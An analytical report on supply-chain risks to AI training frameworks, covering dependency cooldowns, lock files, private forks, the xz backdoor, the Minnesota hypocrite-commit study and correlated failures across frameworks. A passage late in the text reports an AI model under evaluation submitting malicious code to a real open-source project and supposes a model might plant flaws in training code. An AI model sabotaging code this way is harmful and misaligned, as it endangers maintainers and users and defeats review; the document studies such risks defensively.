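Programmers call such a deliberate delay a dependency cooldown. Willison quotes the developer William Woodruff, who argues that cooldowns would stop most high-profile attacks of this kind and cost almost nothing to set up. Since April 2026, pip has been able to ignore any package less than a chosen number of days old.

A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of Lightning and LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined within hours. It would not have stopped torchtriton, which was available for several days. A seven-day wait would have been enough in all four cases.

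| Case | No wait | One day | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | At risk for about 5 days | At risk for about 4 days | Avoided |
| PyTorch Lightning, LiteLLM (twice) | At risk | Avoided | Avoided |
| Format flaw | Safe about 11 weeks before disclosure | A day less | A week less |
| Memory flaw | Exposed for about 4 months | A day more | A week more |
| A flaw that attackers exploit within a day of the fix | Usually safe | Exposed for a day | Exposed for a week |

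The last row is the main argument against waiting, and a small calculation shows when it should win. Let m be the number of malicious releases a year that a lab would install if it never waited, and s the share of them that nobody has caught after w days. Let f be the number of urgent fixes a year, and h the chance, for each day that a fix is late, that an attacker uses the flaw to get into the lab. The average number of break-ins a year is then roughly

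m·s + f·h·w

One of the four malicious releases was still available after a day and none were after a week, so s is 1 with no wait, 0.25 after one day and 0 after seven. Suppose that without waiting, the lab would install one malicious release every two years (m = 0.5), and that it needs ten urgent fixes a year.

| Daily chance of attack through an unfixed flaw (h) | No wait | One day | Seven days |
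|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as for an isolated cluster | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.07 |
| 1%, as for a server on the internet | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.7 |
| 1%, but 80% of urgent fixes skip the wait | 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.14 |

With these invented numbers, waiting a week is better than waiting a day if h is below about 0.2 per cent. So an isolated training cluster should probably wait longer than a public web server, even if they run some of the same packages. The third row suggests that a lab can limit both dangers if it can recognise most urgent fixes and install them without the usual wait.

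The value of s for a week is too optimistic, because it comes only from attacks that somebody discovered. If 5 per cent of malicious releases lasted more than a week, the seven-day figures would rise by only 0.025, but those releases could be the most harmful, since their makers made an effort to hide them.

Critics also ask who will find the malware if everyone waits. Willison describes cooldowns as a hope that somebody else will spot the attack, and the crash that exposed LiteLLM's March malware happened only because a user had installed it. But much of the detection no longer depends on victims. Security firms scan new packages, and reports from trusted reporters can automatically trigger a quarantine on PyPI, as happened with the telnyx package in March. A few labs waiting a week would also barely reduce the number of early users. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute,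 or about 258,000 over a period as long as the March attack. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000 installations, so nearly half of the installations during the attack automatically took the newest version.

Automatic installations are a bigger risk than an occasional prompt update. Suppose a malicious release is available for two and a half hours. A lab that updates its packages once every 30 days, at a random time, has about a 1 in 290 chance of installing it. A build machine that fetches the newest version every hour is certain to get it.

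### Pinning, mirrors and urgent fixes

Pinning dependencies to specific versions stops new releases from being installed automatically. LiteLLM's official system image, which customers ran, had pinned dependencies and didn't use the malicious March packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. But of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent had version requirements loose enough to accept the malicious packages, according to the analysis that Willison quotes.

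Specifying only a version number gives weak protection against tampering. Projects that requested a particular version of Trivy still got the attackers' code, because the attackers had changed what the version labels pointed to. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each package's version and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. In July 2026 PyPI also began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that someone with a stolen token can't add a malicious file to a version people already trust.

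Pinned packages don't receive fixes, so a lab that pins versions also has to update them regularly. It might lock a new set of package versions every month, choosing only versions at least a week old, then test the set and install it on every machine. A team in the middle of a long training run could keep its old set and take only urgent fixes.

An internal mirror, a lab's own copy of the packages it allows, makes a waiting period easier to enforce. If every machine can install only from the mirror, the lab sets the waiting period once, and no device can miss the setting, as two OpenAI devices did in the TanStack attack. The mirror should also use only one approved source for each package name. A mirror that combined PyTorch's index with PyPI and preferred PyPI would have served the malicious torchtriton. Staff must also delete malicious files from the mirror, because PyPI's quarantine doesn't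 remove copies a lab has already made.

The waiting period has to cover system images as well as Python packages. The October malware was also in LiteLLM's ready-made images, and the company didn't finish replacing them until 14:20, almost an hour after PyPI quarantined the package. A lab that delayed its PyPI installations but always fetched the image labelled "latest" could still have got the malware.

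Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already let security fixes skip the waiting period by default, according to PyPI, but somebody still has to decide which fixes are urgent. OSV rated PyTorch's memory flaw as high severity, while Debian's maintainers called it minor. Both judgements can be reasonable, because the flaw matters a lot to a team that opens strangers' checkpoints and very little to one that opens only its own. A lab needs to judge each flaw by how an attacker could reach it on the lab's machines.

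Attackers can also exploit an exception for security fixes. If a lab waived the wait whenever a project described a release as a security fix, someone who had stolen the project's publishing account could write that in the release notes. It is safer to require an advisory from a separate source and have an engineer compare the new code with the old before installing it. This takes a few hours for a small change, still much less than a week.

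Sometimes a lab can protect itself without installing anything. Staff could stop opening outside checkpoints until a fix for the loader has passed its waiting period, or open them only on a machine with no network connection and no sensitive data. Such precautions were among the few options for labs using the standard packages during the four months when the memory flaw was public and no stable release fixed it.

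### What changes with a private fork

A private fork makes it easier to adopt one fix without the rest of a release. Debian's page on the memory flaw links to a single change that fixes it. A lab with a fork could have copied that change as soon as it appeared in PyTorch's public code, without waiting for 2.10.0. Its engineers would have had a few lines to review and test instead of several months of changes, and a training run in progress could have continued with the same arithmetic.

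A fork also keeps out malicious packages that differ from the public source. In a small example of how separate builds help, LiteLLM (2026) reported that customers who used its private enterprise release weren't affected in October, when its public release process built and signed malware.

To copy an individual security fix, a lab has to know that the fix exists. A team that picks changes one at a time will probably skip a fix whose description doesn't mention security, as happened with libheif in Debian. Installing a new public version brings in every fix it contains, including those not labeled as security fixes. A lab may therefore do better to merge everything on a regular schedule and copy individual changes only in an emergency.

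Even a project's own developers can leave a fix out of one version when they maintain several. On 3 September 2026, LiteLLM's engineers fixed a fault that used up memory, but only in the version they were preparing to release next. Two days later they declared an older branch stable without adding the fix to it, and a customer's servers crashed repeatedly between 7 and 9 September. A fork is in effect one more version, and only its owners will check it.

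Repairs get harder to copy as the fork drifts from the original. Debian 11 still used PyTorch 1.7.1, years older than the code the fix was written for, which may be part of why its repair took seven months. Scanning tools also become less reliable, since many check only version numbers. Such tools would flag a fork of 2.8 as vulnerable even after the lab had copied in the fix, and would miss the flaw in a fork of 2.10 whose engineers had accidentally removed the fix during a merge. The lab needs its own test for each important flaw, such as a harmless checkpoint that the repaired loader should refuse.

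Lightning and LiteLLM are separate packages from PyTorch, so a fork of PyTorch also wouldn't have kept out their malicious versions. A lab with a fork still needs lock files, a mirror and a waiting period for the rest of its software.

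## Whether public review catches deliberately planted code

Someone who plants code, unlike someone who makes a mistake, chooses where the flaw goes and what it looks like. They can put it in a file that reviewers seldom open, present it as a routine fix, and make it act only on a secret signal. Anderson's theorem assumes that testers find bugs at random, so it doesn't apply to planted code.

If planted code acts only when it receives a particular eight-byte password, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, and a fuzzer that guesses blindly 1,000 times a second would need about 290 million years on average to find the right one. Doubling the number of testers would still leave an average of 145 million years, though it helps a good deal with ordinary bugs. In practice, somebody has to read and understand the code or notice a side effect.

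### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known case is xz Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone, as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch on 29 October 2021 and many useful ones after that. During 2022, other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control.

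By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly. As co-maintainer, Jia Tan didn't need anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). The persona wrote more than 500 patches across several projects (*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, 2025). *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) counts only eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the code) in xz itself, all from 2024.

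Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in binary test files. Testing a compression library requires damaged sample files, and people cannot read those the way they read code. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release packages but not in the public repository. On Debian, Fedora and some related systems, the SSH server loads the xz library, so the backdoor could let anyone who held a certain private key run commands on the machine without logging in.

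Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A refused login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Freund first suspected Debian's copy of the liblzma library, then found that the original was at fault. He alerted Debian on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the first backdoored release came out.

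By then the code was in Debian's testing and unstable versions, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta. Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt it too. It hadn't reached the stable releases that most servers run, and Przymus and Durieux know of no attack that used it. If it had reached those releases, a lab's choice of training framework would not have protected the lab.

### Openness and luck

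Supporters of open source can point out that Freund wasn't a security researcher and didn't need permission to investigate. Anyone could compare the release packages with the repository. By the time Freund published the warning, one colleague in the field had isolated the injected code and another had written a script to detect it. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the project during the last phase of the attack and 322 people who took part after it became public. A customer who noticed a slow login in a closed product might only have been able to report it and wait.

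But nobody found the backdoor by reading the code. It had caused errors in a memory-checking tool on 4 March, but Jia Tan explained them away with a fake fix. The delay Freund noticed came from a slow search through the program's memory, and a more efficient backdoor might have escaped attention. Przymus and Durieux say "a stroke of luck" helped.

A user found the first clue to the xz backdoor by luck, and it was quick to follow up because the software was open. The case is therefore better evidence for having many users than for having many reviewers. It is also a poor test of review, since Jia Tan could approve their own changes. PyTorch has far more paid engineers than xz had, so a closer parallel to xz is one of the small packages that a training job installs alongside PyTorch.

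Even a modest audit might have helped. Somebody who closely examined a random tenth of Jia Tan's commits would have had a 57 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of picking at least one of the eight malicious ones, though they would still have had to recognise it as malicious. Building xz from the repository was a surer protection, because the repository didn't contain the script that activated the malicious code. Arch Linux switched to this method on the day Freund raised the alarm.

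### The University of Minnesota's test

The Linux kernel has many more reviewers than xz, and Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether those reviewers would catch planted flaws. In August 2020, for *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, they emailed the kernel's developers three patches of fewer than five lines each. Each patch fixed a real minor bug but also completed the conditions for a "use-after-free", a worse bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

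Wu and Lu wrote that they pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct fix as soon as a maintainer approved a patch. Other accounts of the test differ. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board listed five emails, not three, in a timeline quoted by the developer Pavel Machek (2021). According to a blog summary of the board's findings, Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*, four of the five patches were flawed and maintainers rejected them. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the buggy code reached the main kernel. The test is therefore weak evidence that review fails, and five emails are too few to show how often it does.

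The paper's percentages come from something else. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs that developers had introduced between January 2015 and August 2020, apparently by accident, and calculated

catch rate = bugs caught in review / (bugs caught in review + bugs that got through)

Reviewers caught 56.6 per cent of bugs in the baseline group, and 19.4 per cent of those that depended on two pieces of code running at the same time. Both figures are upper limits, because nobody can count the bugs that remain undiscovered. Someone planting a flaw can choose the kind that is hardest to catch, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often review catches planted code.

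Someone planting code can also try again after a rejection. Even at the higher catch rate of 56.6 per cent, the chance that at least one of three flawed patches gets through is 1 − 0.566³, or 82 per cent. This assumes the three reviews are independent, but a maintainer who receives several bad patches from an unknown address may start to review more carefully.

The test caused an uproar because the kernel's developers hadn't agreed to take part. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security specialists complained to the conference that had accepted the paper, saying the research involved experiments on people. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) replied that they were studying a process, not individuals, and that the university's ethics board had ruled it wasn't human research. But they had gone to the board only after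 critics suggested it, and they admitted wasting maintainers' time.

The argument continued in reader comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One of the people who had complained argued that it is unethical to harm people in an experiment without their consent, even if the only harm is lost time. Another reader thought the comparison with medical experiments was absurd, and pointed out that a real attacker wouldn't have confessed afterwards.

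In April 2021 a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, asked developers to stop accepting patches from the University of Minnesota. Developers then had to recheck 435 earlier commits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A commenter on LWN counted 85 people whom the board thanked for this work. Machek noted that the university's patches from 2021 had involved no deception. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, acknowledging that they should have sought approval from the kernel's leaders first. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed".

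The objections seem right, but they make it harder to measure how well public review works. Few researchers are likely to repeat the test without permission, and reviewers who know about a test may read more carefully than usual.

### Other attempts, and a tool for catching them

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) concludes that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. In 2021, attackers broke into the server hosting the source code of the programming language PHP and added a backdoor, which developers caught before any official release. In 2010 and 2011, attackers replaced the release packages of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the tampered versions remained available for days. The ProFTPD and vsFTPd attacks resemble the malicious releases of 2026, which outsiders noticed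 within minutes or hours.

In July 2026 an AI model under evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to SC Media (2026), a member of the public warned the maintainer, who rejected the code. Public review succeeded in this case, but the institute cautioned that the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

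Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool meant to make detection depend less on vigilance. Lily fuzzes each new version of a program for ten minutes and records which kinds of request it makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the same input didn't produce in the old one. A login program that suddenly opens a command shell would meet both conditions.

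In tests on 13 projects, Lily caught planted backdoors in 90 per cent of runs on single commits and 83 per cent of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2 per cent of harmless commits. If PyTorch accepted 10,000 commits a year, it would get about 20 false alarms, few enough for somebody to check them all. However, only three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks. When the testers assumed an attacker had tampered with Lily's record of normal behaviour, detection fell to about half. A stricter mode restored detection but raised more false alarms.

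Lily would be much less useful against model sabotage. Kokkonis and colleagues reason that any meaningful backdoor must make requests to the operating system, which is true of code that steals weights or lets in an intruder. Code that slightly alters some gradients only has to do different arithmetic, so the program's requests to the operating system could stay the same.

### Planted code inside a lab

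Strangers can't send patches to a private framework, and the lab knows who holds each account. Public projects often don't know who their contributors are. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* found that 95.4 per cent of GitHub users had never signed a commit, a step that ties a change to its author's cryptographic key. The real identity of Jia Tan, the contributor who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, is still unknown.

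But an employee working on a lab's in-house framework already has the trust that Jia Tan spent more than a year earning. Fewer people can examine the employee's code, and they are colleagues who may share a manager and a deadline. Participants at a meeting on government software observed that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open source can examine the code and the process behind it (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). For an in-house framework, the vendor is the lab itself. Przymus and Durieux expect that a commercial company would also find it very hard to detect an attacker as patient as the one who targeted xz.

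The public evidence about insiders consists of scattered cases. In 2008, a contractor who had just lost their job at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae hid a script that would have wiped thousands of servers three months later. Another engineer found it by chance within days. A developer at an Ohio company planted code that locked out colleagues when the company disabled the developer's account in 2019. Nobody noticed the code until it locked them out.

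The case closest to AI training is from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, it said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. ByteDance said its commercial models weren't affected, but didn't explain in its statement how staff had discovered the interference.

Internal review does sometimes catch planted code. In December 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper announced that its own code review had found unauthorised code in its firewall software, including a hidden way to log in. Some of that code had been in released products since 2012. Whether an insider or an intruder put it there, private review took about three years to find it, compared with 33 days for xz. Two cases can't settle much, especially as companies can keep quiet about planted code they find and there is no way to count what they miss.

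Knowing which account submitted a change is also less useful when the employee didn't write the code. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions that September. An engineer who submits such code may understand it little better than the reviewer does. An insider could also plant a flaw and blame the model if someone noticed it.

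A model might plant code itself if an attacker has tampered with it or its training has gone wrong. The July incident makes this more plausible, but it happened in an evaluation with safeguards switched off. No lab has publicly reported finding such code in its own training software.

AI can also help with review, because a model can read every change, including the tedious ones. But five copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so they are likely to catch fewer than five independent reviewers would. If five reviewers each had an independent 19.4 per cent chance of catching a flaw, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.806⁵, or 66 per cent. If all five had the same blind spots, it would stay at 19.4 per cent. A lab whose model both writes and reviews the code is closer to the second case. It could reduce the problem by using a competitor's model for review, if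 it were willing to let that model see its code.

### What each arrangement is more likely to catch

The comparison depends on who planted the code and what it does. The table gives a judgement for each kind of planted code, based on a small number of cases.

| Planted code | Shared public framework | In-house framework |
|---|---|---|
| A package that differs from the published source | Good chance of discovery, often within hours, because outsiders scan and compare packages | Upstream packages of the framework can't bring it in; only the lab can notice tampering with its own builds |
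| A flawed patch from a stranger | Review catches an unknown share | Strangers can't submit one |
| A change by a trusted maintainer or employee | Weak before release; outsiders may notice side effects later | Weak unless a second person must approve every change; easier to trace to an account |
| Code that acts only on a very large cluster | Few outsiders could ever trigger it | The lab's staff can trigger it, but few people are looking |
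| Code that slightly alters a model's training | Poor | Poor |

An in-house framework is therefore better at keeping planted code out, while a public one is better at exposing it once it has spread. A private fork gives a lab some of both advantages, but only if the lab's engineers read upstream changes before merging them.

There is hardly any evidence on whether public review catches sabotage of training. Neither the Minnesota test nor Lily's trials included a planted error in a gradient. Such an error might change nothing that anyone routinely measures, whereas the xz backdoor changed how long a login took, which Freund could time.

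A lab could gather some of this evidence ethically, because it can get consent from its own staff. Engineers could agree that at some point in the coming year a small team would submit harmless flaws to the lab's private fork, some in ordinary code and some in gradient calculations, and remove them before any real training run. The share that reviewers caught would directly measure how well in-house review detects planted flaws. PyTorch's maintainers could agree to the same exercise on a separate branch, which would allow the first fair comparison of public and private review.

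## Whether separately written frameworks fail separately

In the model of five labs with five frameworks, the frameworks were assumed to fail independently, so the chance of a breach at all five labs in one year was only 0.001 per cent. But programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake, and software engineers have measured how often they do.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

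In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at universities in Virginia and California the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the screening wouldn't remove the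 same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

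Chance alone could produce a small excess, so Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − μ) / σ

where K is the observed number of tests with joint failures, μ the number expected under independence, and σ the typical size of chance variation, here about 11. Any z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. The result was 100.5.

In one pair, for example, a Virginia program failed on 2,297 tests and a California program failed on 936. If the failures had been independent, both programs would have failed on the same test about twice, but this happened 325 times.

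About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of half a degree and one degree are 0.99996 and 0.99985, so a comparison with limited precision can treat the two angles as equal. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of numerical analysis, not an unclear specification. People who write kernels for training frameworks can easily make similar mistakes.

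A majority vote among three of the separately written programs would still have prevented about 95 per cent of the failures. According to the published counts, the average program failed on 702 of the million tests, while a vote among three programs chosen at random would have failed on about 37. In theory, the vote would have failed on only about one if the programs had failed independently.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had themselves warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The longest of the 27 programs they tested had about 1,000 lines, while PyTorch has hundreds of thousands. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment, however large,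 can justify assuming that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently.

### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who work separately can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with chance θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

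E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and its square is the rate at which two frameworks would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, and otherwise it raises the joint failure rate.

Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 per cent of all inputs. If versions failed independently across all inputs, two would fail together on 0.01 per cent. But because both can fail only on hard inputs, they fail together on 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1 per cent, which is ten times as many. If instead 2 per cent of inputs were hard and each version had a 50 per cent chance of failing on them, each would still fail on 1 per cent of all inputs, but two would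 fail together on 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times the rate under independence.

For a training framework, the hard inputs might be arrays of awkward sizes, numbers near the limit of their format, or jobs that run on unusually many chips. Two teams could both test the ordinary cases thoroughly and miss the same unusual ones.

Littlewood and Miller extended this theory to teams that use different methods. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), they argued that such differences may make a set of versions more dependable. If the inputs that are hard for one team are easy for the other, their programs may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, or never. A second framework should therefore help more if its design is different. JAX was built around compiling whole functions, while PyTorch by default runs one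 operation at a time, so different things are probably hard to get right in each. This difference is smaller for a lab that uses PyTorch's compiler for speed.

### Flaws that operating systems share

Operating systems resemble frameworks more closely than student programs do, because they are large and attackers search them for flaws. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 2,270 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database recorded in 11 server operating systems between 1994 and 2011. The table shows four of the 55 possible pairs of systems. Its last column leaves out flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker can't exploit over a network.

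| Pair | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared, as a percentage of the smaller total | Shared flaws in the core system that work over a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 1% | 2 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 31% | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 37% | 33 |
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 84% | 40 |

Common ancestry seems to explain most of the difference. OpenBSD and FreeBSD have separate development teams but descend from the same Unix code, and more than a third of OpenBSD's recorded flaws were also in FreeBSD. OpenBSD and Windows have little code in common, and they shared almost no recorded flaws.

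Systems can also share a flaw because they follow the same design. Seven of the flaws that attackers could exploit over a network affected four or more systems. Three of the seven, including the most widespread, concerned TCP, the rules that computers follow to exchange data over the internet. Garcia and colleagues counted six systems affected by the most widespread flaw, although their earlier paper, *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011), had counted nine. The earlier paper attributes the flaw to the design of TCP, so a team that wrote its own TCP code from scratch could still have reproduced it.

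The 2011 paper also tested how much protection a mixture of operating systems gives. Garcia and colleagues imagined a service that runs on four machines and keeps working correctly as long as an attacker controls no more than one. They used flaws recorded up to 2005 to choose the operating systems, then counted the shared flaws that came to light from 2006 to 2010. Four copies of Debian, the best single choice, had nine, each of which would have exposed all four machines. A mixture of Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD had one, which affected two of the four machines and would still have been enough to defeat the service.

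Different releases of one system gave some protection too. Garcia and colleagues compared three releases each of Debian and Red Hat, dated between 1999 and 2007. Of the 15 possible pairs, 11 shared no core flaw that was exploitable over a network, and the other four shared one each. Labs that run PyTorch versions several years apart may get a similar benefit by accident, though labs on the older version also keep flaws that upstream has fixed.

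These counts could err in either direction. The database lists only reported flaws, and researchers pay more attention to popular systems, so some flaws recorded for one system may exist unnoticed in another. But an attacker may need a different exploit for each system even when the flaw is the same.

### Running the same model on two frameworks

Researchers have used differential testing to find mistakes in frameworks since at least 2019, when Pham and colleagues presented CRADLE. The tool ran 30 trained models through Keras, a library that could use Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or the University of Montreal's Theano for its calculations. By comparing the results, CRADLE found 12 bugs.

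Later tools generate their own models. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built models with varied combinations of operations, ran them on PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, and recorded the largest difference between any two outputs. They reported 19 new crashes, 16 of which developers confirmed, and 175 cases in which a framework returned an invalid number or the frameworks disagreed.

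Such tests don't need large models. In Zou and colleagues' study of an older tool, Gandalf, the slower half of its models took an average of 794 seconds to reveal each bug, while the faster half took 110. A lab could therefore run many small comparisons in the time a few large ones would take.

A disagreement is harder to interpret than a crash, because two correct programs can round differently. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs appeared to fail only because they did their calculations in a different order. Knight and Leveson dealt with this by giving all their students the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. The function prevented false alarms, but four students misused it when comparing cosines.

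For image classifiers, CRADLE checked how far the correct label moved up or down in the model's ranking, so tiny numerical differences usually didn't matter. This check works less well for training, because a gradient has no correct label to rank.

A lab could instead average over many comparisons. Rounding differences tend to scatter around zero, while a bug often pushes results in one direction. Suppose rounding makes two frameworks' results differ by about 1 per cent in a typical comparison, and a bug shifts one of them by 0.1 per cent. After n comparisons, rounding still moves the average by about

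1% / √n

With 100 comparisons that is 0.1 per cent, as large as the bug. With 10,000 it is 0.01 per cent, and the bug stands out. Engineers could then repeat the calculation in slow but very precise 64-bit arithmetic to see which framework is further from the right answer. Averaging would still miss a bug that affects only rare inputs.

Comparing two programs' answers is useful even when their failures are far from independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, when a randomly chosen program failed, another randomly chosen program failed on the same test about 2 per cent of the time, around 36 times as often as independence predicts. A lab that compared the two programs' answers would still have noticed at least 98 per cent of the first program's failures. But running a second framework on the machines that hold the weights only increases the risk of theft, as the earlier calculation showed.

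Some safety systems already work by comparing the results of two programs. Knight and Leveson described an Airbus A310 system that ran two programs to control the wing's slats and flaps and disconnected if the programs' results differed by more than a set amount. Swedish railways turned signals red when two control programs gave different results. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each could stop safely. A lab can also stop safely by pausing a training run and going back to a checkpoint, provided it compares results often enough to have a clean one.

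### Three faults on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its Claude models for customers on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three unrelated faults and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). All three occurred in serving finished models, not in training. They are still useful evidence about frameworks because one was in XLA, the compiler JAX also uses for training.

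The dates in the table come from that account, from Anthropic's status page as quoted by Willison (2025), and from the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

| Fault | Where it occurred | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Anthropic's own service, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock | 5 August to 4 September; until 16 September on Vertex AI and 18 September on Bedrock |
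| A wrong setting corrupted the output | TPUs | 25 August to 2 September |
| XLA compiled an operation incorrectly | TPUs | About 26 August to 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5; until 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

The compiler fault was in a fast method for finding the most likely next tokens, or fragments of text. The method sometimes returned the wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so an engineer could repeat a request that had gone wrong and get a good answer. An older workaround for a rounding problem also hid the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround in August.

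Using different kinds of chips limited how far two of the faults spread. A mistake in the TPU compiler can't affect an answer computed on a GPU or a Trainium chip, so some customers were never exposed to it. But the routing fault was in software above the chips and reached customers on all three services.

The variety of hardware also made the faults harder to diagnose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that each bug had different symptoms on different platforms and occurred at different rates. So the complaints didn't point to a single cause. With one kind of chip, the compiler fault could have affected everyone, but engineers would have had more consistent complaints to work from. It is unclear how much time this would have saved, since three faults overlapping for a week would be confusing on any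 hardware.

Anthropic ran the same models on three kinds of chip, so its engineers could send identical requests to each and compare the model's next-token probabilities. To catch the compiler fault, they would have had to send requests in the batch sizes of the live service rather than one at a time.

### What separate frameworks still share

When a lab runs PyTorch and JAX on the same GPUs, the two frameworks share most of their lower layers. Moving JAX to TPUs separates more of the stack, but not all of it.

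| Layer | PyTorch and JAX on the same GPUs | PyTorch on GPUs, JAX on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Python and common packages such as NumPy | Shared | Shared |
| PyPI and GitHub, which distribute the code | Shared | Shared |
| Compilers | Partly shared, since both stacks use the LLVM compiler project and Triton | Mostly separate |
| Kernel and communication libraries, drivers | Mostly shared (cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL, NVIDIA's driver) | Separate |
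| The chip's arithmetic | Shared | Separate |
| Linux | Shared | Shared |

The shared layers matter more than their size suggests. Suppose each lab's whole stack has a 10 per cent yearly chance of a usable flaw. Let 3 percentage points of that come from layers that all the labs share, and the rest from each lab's own framework, which then has a 7.2 per cent chance of a flaw. For two labs with different frameworks, the chance that both have a usable flaw is

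0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072² = 3.5%

If the two labs' risks were fully independent, the joint risk would be 1 per cent. The shared layers account for less than a third of each lab's risk but about 86 per cent of the joint risk. For five labs, the chance that all have a usable flaw in the same year is 3 per cent, about 3,000 times the 0.001 per cent in the earlier model. Labs that already use different frameworks would therefore gain little from making the frameworks still more different, and much more from varying or hardening the shared layers underneath.

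The same problem limits comparisons between frameworks. If PyTorch and JAX both used the NVIDIA matrix units that DeepSeek found to be imprecise, and used them in the same way, they would produce the same imprecise answer. To detect the error, a lab would have to compare the result with one from another kind of chip or from a more precise calculation.

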